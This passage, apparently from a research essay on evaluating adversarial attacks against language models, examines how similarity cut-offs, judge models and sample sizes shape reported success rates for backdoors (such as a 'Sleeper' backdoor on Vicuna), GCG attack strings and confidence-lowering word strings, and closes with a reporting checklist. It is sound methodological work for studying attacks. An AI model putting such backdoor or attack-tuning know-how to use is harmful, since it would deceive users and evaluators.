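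Weakening an attack can close the gap in scores between successes and failures. After the model Vicuna was trained further on clean data, a different backdoor called Sleeper succeeded 75.1% of the time, but the average score was still 0.932. Even if every success scored a perfect 1, the failures would have averaged 0.73. Some of them were probably close to the cut-off, so lowering it slightly could have raised the success rate considerably.

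The 0.85 cut-off also affects how ordinary answers are scored. Liu and colleagues use it to measure how well a model handles normal requests, by comparing its output with a reference answer. Llama 2 without any backdoor averaged 0.735, and only 18.4% of its answers counted as correct. Most of the rejected answers are presumably fine but worded differently from the reference, and a lower cut-off would accept many more of them.

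These results differ from the sharp drop that Sultana and colleagues saw on text-message spam because the scores are distributed differently. A cut-off has a large effect when many texts score close to it, as with the spam messages that Llama apparently scored at exactly 6, and little effect when few texts do or when failing it has no consequences. Searches tend to produce scores clustered near the cut-off, because an attack that may change a text down to a similarity of 0.9 can benefit from using most of that allowance.

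*One Attack to Fool Them All* plots the success rate against the cut-off for models' descriptions of altered images. If the curve stays flat and drops only as the cut-off nears 1, the attack either hits its target or misses completely. A steady slope means that many descriptions are partly right, so the reported rate depends on how close to the target researchers require them to be. A text attack needs a second curve showing how much of the original text survived.

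### What a paper needs to report

To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know at least the following:

1. What "valid" means. It could be the same label, the same meaning or the same usefulness to the attacker. The rewritten spam in Sultana and colleagues' example would serve a spammer just as well, but it mentions a subscription that the original doesn't.
2. Which model produced the score, which texts it compared and what the cut-off was. The paper should also state whether the cut-off applied during the search or afterwards, and what happened to texts that failed it.
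3. How many texts the researchers attacked, how many attacks fooled the model, and how many of those passed each later check. With these counts, readers could have worked out Sharma and colleagues' rejection rates for themselves.
4. How the success rate changes at nearby cut-offs, including the next point up and down if the judge uses a short scale.
5. Whether the judge that scored the final results also guided the search, or trained the model that did.
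6. How often people agree with the judge's decision to pass or fail a text, measured on successful attacks and at the cut-off used.
7. What happens without the attack, or with random changes, and how much the results vary between runs.

What counts as a success can change how effective an attack looks. Obadinma and Zhu tested short strings of words that an algorithm had chosen to lower a model's confidence. These strings lowered Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence by 10.3 points, while random words lowered it by only 0.3 because they often raised it. The two look almost equally effective if any change in confidence counts as a success, since the chosen words changed it on 66.2% of questions and random words on 57.7%.

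They also count how often an attack changes an answer that was already wrong. Across their tests, the attack that swaps, deletes and replaces words changed 74.0% of wrong answers and 42.0% of correct ones. One of their three sets consists of true-or-false questions, where changing a wrong answer normally makes it right.

In Sharma and colleagues' test of GCG on Gemma 3 1B at a threshold of 0.99, the attack changed the answer to 12 of the 15 questions that the model had answered faithfully, and 3 of those 12 rewordings passed the entailment test. The final success rate is 20%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%.
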